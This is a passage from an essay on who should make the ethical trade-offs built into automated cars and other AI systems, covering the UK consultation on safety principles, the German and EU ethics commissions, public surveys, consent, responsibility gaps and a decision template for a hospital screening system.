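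Few of the people at risk took part in the first round. The Department for Transport's summary of responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. These included 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups. Of the 59 respondents who answered the question about a fairness principle, 85% wanted one. Some opponents thought fairness was irrelevant to road safety, or that planned international rules already covered it. Several respondents asked for crash data broken down by type of road user, which would at least show the effects of design C.

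The principles can also conflict, and the draft doesn't rank them. A car must obey traffic law and respond safely to emergency services, but a driver may have to break a rule to let an ambulance through. The Department gave this example of a conflict in its 2025 questions, but the draft principle on traffic law contains no exception for it.

The statement was still a draft in late 2026. Comments were due by 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport industry body ITS UK supported the draft as a foundation for regulation. The Department expects the wider legal framework to be in place in the second half of 2027. Once it is, the transport secretary must report every year on how the cars perform, and a regulator will be able to investigate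 and penalise companies. This would let the government correct a bad decision more directly than most other candidates for making the judgement could.

The Act also requires the local licensing authority to consent to driverless services that resemble taxis. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes road danger, congestion, accessibility and emergency services among the criteria for consent. A city can therefore consider conditions on its own streets, but if every city asked for something different, one fleet might need several sets of requirements.

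### Two expert commissions

In 2016, before Germany wrote its law, its transport ministry appointed a 14-member commission led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017.

Several of the rules are definite. Governments should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to do less harm than human drivers. In an unavoidable crash, software must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. The commission based these rules on human dignity, the first protection in the German constitution. Germany's 2021 law gave some of the rules legal force.

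The members had more trouble deciding how the number of people harmed should matter. They accepted that general programming to reduce injuries might be justifiable, and argued that it need not violate anyone's dignity if it reduced every road user's risk equally. Design C would not meet that condition. But they could not fully agree on whether a car may ever sacrifice one person to save several, and their report recommended further study. They also thought that genuine dilemmas depend too much on the circumstances for anyone to standardise the answer. This leaves programmers with a problem, because the car will still do something in those circumstances.

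The European Commission's expert group, which also had 14 members and was chaired by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, published 20 recommendations in 2020. It approached the problem differently, starting from principles such as justice, solidarity and avoiding harm, and considering how cars distribute risk throughout ordinary driving. It recommended that cars reduce existing inequalities, for example by behaving differently around cyclists so that cyclists are as well protected as other people. It doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, but thought the behaviour could still be ethical if it resulted from the way the car continuously distributed risk to make roads safer and more equal.

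This gives an engineer a reason to reject design C, but no figures for a better design. The group did not specify how much extra protection cyclists should get or how much risk passengers should accept in return. It addressed its recommendations to manufacturers, policymakers and researchers, which returned part of that decision to the manufacturers.

One of the recommendations was to investigate when automated cars might break traffic rules. *Ethics of automated vehicles* develops this idea using speeding and mounting the pavement as examples. It proposes that governments, with input from citizens, define "ethical goal functions" for cars to optimise. These could differ between regions and change over time. A government would then set something like the weights in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. But the proposal also lets companies vary their cars' behaviour to suit their brands. Unless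 the government limited this, a company could advertise a sportier drive that left cyclists less room.

Both commissions had the expertise to spot problems that legislators might miss, and they worked faster than most parliaments. They had less authority because nobody elected them, and the German commission included no representative of a pedestrians' or cyclists' organisation. The pool of experts is also small. Nick Reed, a road-safety consultant who sat on the European group, later helped run the British government's public workshops on the safety standard. His experience was surely useful, but a government that consults a commission and then the public may hear from some of the same people twice.

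### The organisation that uses the machine

A ministry or hospital often has to decide before any commission has considered its case. The British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive divides the work roughly as follows:

| Responsibility | Who carries it | Question about an automatic sentry gun |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Project teams, under a Responsible AI Senior Officer, with more serious risks going to more senior people | Will the soldier supervising it have a real chance to refuse to fire? |
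| Legal | Legal advisers, including those who review new weapons | Can it distinguish fighters from civilians as the law of war requires? |
| Safety | The people already responsible for safety under defence rules, including named duty holders for risks to life | How likely is it to fire on people at its own base? |

This division keeps a good answer to one question from being accepted as an answer to another. A gun could be lawful and very unlikely to shoot its own side, yet give the soldier only half a second to overrule it. The ethical assessment should reveal that problem. But a question can also be left with nobody responsible for it. Suppose the gun sometimes fires warning shots at farmers who work near the fence. The safety team might leave the farmers to the lawyers, while the lawyers might see no breach of the law of war. The officer responsible for ethics would have to notice that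 nobody had decided how often the gun may fire these shots.

Like the pedestrians in design C, the farmers bear a risk for an organisation that doesn't answer to them. If the base is abroad, they can't vote for the government that runs it. A ministry can legitimately decide, within the law, how much risk its own soldiers should accept, but it has a weaker claim to decide for people outside the base.

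Organisations sometimes know things that a national regulator would miss. The UK-RAS Network describes Australian quarries where most of the equipment operators were Aboriginal women, so automation threatened the jobs of one of the country's most disadvantaged groups. The Network understands that the affected workers received retraining. A regulator looking only at accidents would have had no reason to ask who operated the machines.

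### What the public says it wants

The largest survey on automated cars is the Moral Machine, an online experiment by Awad and colleagues. Each visitor saw 13 pairs of crash outcomes and chose which outcome in each pair the car should cause. The outcomes differed in nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. By 2018, the experiment had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The visitors were volunteers, disproportionately young men with a university education.

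The preference for saving the young contradicts the German rule against distinguishing people by age, and another 40 million decisions would not show which of the two should prevail. The German commission argued that each person has equal dignity whatever their age. Anyone who disagrees needs an argument about dignity, or about what the old have already had and the young would lose.

Answers also depend on what people know. For *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, the consultancy DG Cities asked people to guess how many were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. Their average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure, and 92% guessed too low. People who think the roads are much safer than they are may reject an automated car that would save lives.

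Deliberation is meant to help by giving people information and time to argue. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people from Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. They watched a video, questioned experts, sorted driving scenarios and discussed what evidence would persuade them that a car was safe. Organisers surveyed them before and after the workshops on whether "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated cars.

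| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Some of this rise probably came from a graph that placed careful and competent driving above average driving. Participants who had found the phrase vague became more willing to accept it once they understood that it meant better than average. They still disagreed about how much better, and one participant complained that there were "15 different opinions about what it means". In one workshop, some thought it described the best 5% of drivers, while another participant thought it described half of them.

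The participants agreed more about who should decide. They wanted the government to set the benchmark and distrusted companies that assessed themselves. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification and 16 chose real-world safety results. The sample is too small to represent Britain, and none of the study's research questions concerned how cars should divide risk between groups. The transport secretary can therefore learn a good deal from the study about the standard's wording, but almost nothing about design C.

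How people are asked can also change their answer. Reed's consultancy led another project, funded by the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, on how to make automated cars ethical. Workshop participants strongly suggested that the cars should always obey the rules of the road. Survey respondents who had to choose between breaking a rule and causing an injury thought the car should minimise harm. Perhaps the workshop participants were thinking of ordinary driving and the survey respondents of an emergency. An engineer who read only the workshop results would program the car differently from one who read only the survey results.

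Public preferences can show that people don't understand a standard, or that cyclists fear a manoeuvre that engineers thought harmless. They can also help an elected decision-maker choose between options that are all morally acceptable. They can't make an unjust option acceptable, and passengers could easily outnumber the pedestrians whom design C would injure.

### The people nobody asked

If everyone exposed to a risk consented to it, nobody would have to decide on their behalf. Menon argues that consent means something only if people have been told all the particulars of the risk and of their own exposure to it. Few passengers could meet that test. Someone who taps "agree" on a taxi app accepts that the taxi might crash, but probably doesn't know how close it drives to trucks. Better disclosure can help passengers, who can read the company's figures and take the bus instead, but it doesn't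 help pedestrians, because nobody has asked for their consent.

The same thing happens indoors. A woman may agree to let her care robot film her, but her agreement doesn't cover the nurse who visits every morning. The robot could stop recording when the nurse objects, but the woman would then lose protection against falls while the nurse is lifting her. The robot can't fully protect both the nurse's privacy and the woman's safety.

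Where individual consent is impossible, a public body can sometimes decide instead. Menon compares the way automated cars might redistribute risk with adding fluoride to drinking water. Authorities don't get every resident's consent before adding fluoride, but they can offer a decision by an accountable body, published evidence and a chance to object. A council that licensed driverless taxis would owe its residents at least as much, and arguably more, because people who dislike fluoride can buy bottled water but have no similar way to avoid the taxis on their streets.

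People also need a remedy if the decision harms them. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car normally has to compensate the victims of a crash the car causes, and can then seek to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to find the error in the software. Being compensated doesn't mean that she agreed to the risk, and money may not make up for a broken spine.

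### When nobody decides

If nobody answers the engineers' question, they still have to set the car's position in its lane and its threshold for braking. They choose settings that pass the tests and give a comfortable ride, and they may regard this as tuning.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan compare such settings to a bull bar in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019). A bull bar is a rigid frame that protects the front of a vehicle but can make a collision worse for a pedestrian. It may be impossible to tell whether a particular victim would have survived without it, but the effect appears in statistics for many crashes, and European regulators restricted the bars. Software can shift risk in the same way without adding a part to the car that a regulator could see.

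A hypothetical fleet of autonomous cars overtakes cyclists 5 billion times a year and kills one cyclist per 100 million overtakes, or 50 a year. Passengers complain that the cars swerve too much, so an engineer reduces the clearance by 10 centimetres. If the rate rises to 1.2 deaths per 100 million overtakes, the fleet will kill 60 cyclists a year. No investigator could identify which ten died because of the change. The engineer might never learn of the ten extra deaths, particularly if the company tracked only total injuries.

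Commercial pressure makes this more likely. Menon warns that companies may treat safety as a competitive advantage and keep known problems to themselves, and may favour features that attract early customers. She adds that safety engineers have little practice in trading risk against other benefits, because ALARP doesn't provide for it. Engineers who have never made such a trade openly may not notice when they make one in a settings file.

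After a death, it can be hard to say who was responsible. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) describes three causes. The first is a *semantic gap* between what people intend a system to do and what engineers manage to specify. In the cyclists' case, for example, everyone wanted the cars to overtake safely, but nobody wrote down how much risk "safely" allowed.

This can lead to a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody had enough control over the outcome, or enough knowledge of it, to be blamed fairly. The engineer changed one number in response to complaints. Her manager approved a target for comfort, and the regulator approved a car that seemed to meet a vague principle. Each could truthfully say that they never decided to let ten more cyclists die. There may also be a *liability gap* if a victim can't get compensation because the law requires proof of a fault or defect that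 nobody can find.

The Automated Vehicles Act closes part of the responsibility gap by requiring every authorised car to have a company that answers for how it drives, so the regulator will at least know whom to penalise. But the company may still have no record of anyone choosing the clearance, and penalising it after people have died is a poor substitute for asking beforehand what the clearance should be.

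### What to hand over

Engineers can make an answer more likely by asking for it in a form that somebody can use. "What level of false positives is ethically acceptable?" will probably come back unanswered. The hospital screening system from earlier, with its two alarm thresholds, could produce a single page like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How many healthy people may the hospital send for further tests to find one more ill patient? |
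| Options | A low threshold, a high threshold, or no system |
| Effect on ill patients, per 10,000 people screened | The low threshold misses 5 of 100; the high one misses 15 |
| Effect on healthy people, per 10,000 people screened | The low threshold flags 990; the high one flags 297 |
| Decision-maker | The medical director, by name, after hearing from former patients |
| Review | If the system misses more than 8% of ill patients in a year, if a safer follow-up test appears, or if the hospital starts screening a different population |

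The engineers should also fill in a row for the effects of having no system, using the hospital's current results. Without that row, the director can compare the two thresholds but can't tell whether either is an improvement. The engineers should also list any option they have already rejected and explain why. If the system works less well for some groups of patients, each of those groups needs its own line.

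The decision-maker has to be a specific person or body with authority over the people in the table, because "stakeholders" in general can't sign anything. For the screening system, a medical director can reasonably claim that authority, since the hospital already owes a duty of care to everyone it screens. The operator of design C can't claim it over pedestrians, so its engineers would have to send their page to the licensing authority or the transport secretary.

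Problems short of a disaster should also trigger a review. UK-RAS Network suggest that people may find it easier to reconsider their principles after an accident, when they face an immediate problem. That is probably true, but a rising number of missed illnesses is also an immediate problem if someone has agreed in advance to treat it as one. The director should also record the reasons for the decision, so that a successor can tell whether a new follow-up test undermines them.

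Finally, the page needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the deadline is missed. For a new system, the safest rule is to keep it switched off while the hospital carries on as before. Otherwise, patients will be screened at whatever threshold the last test engineer left in the software.
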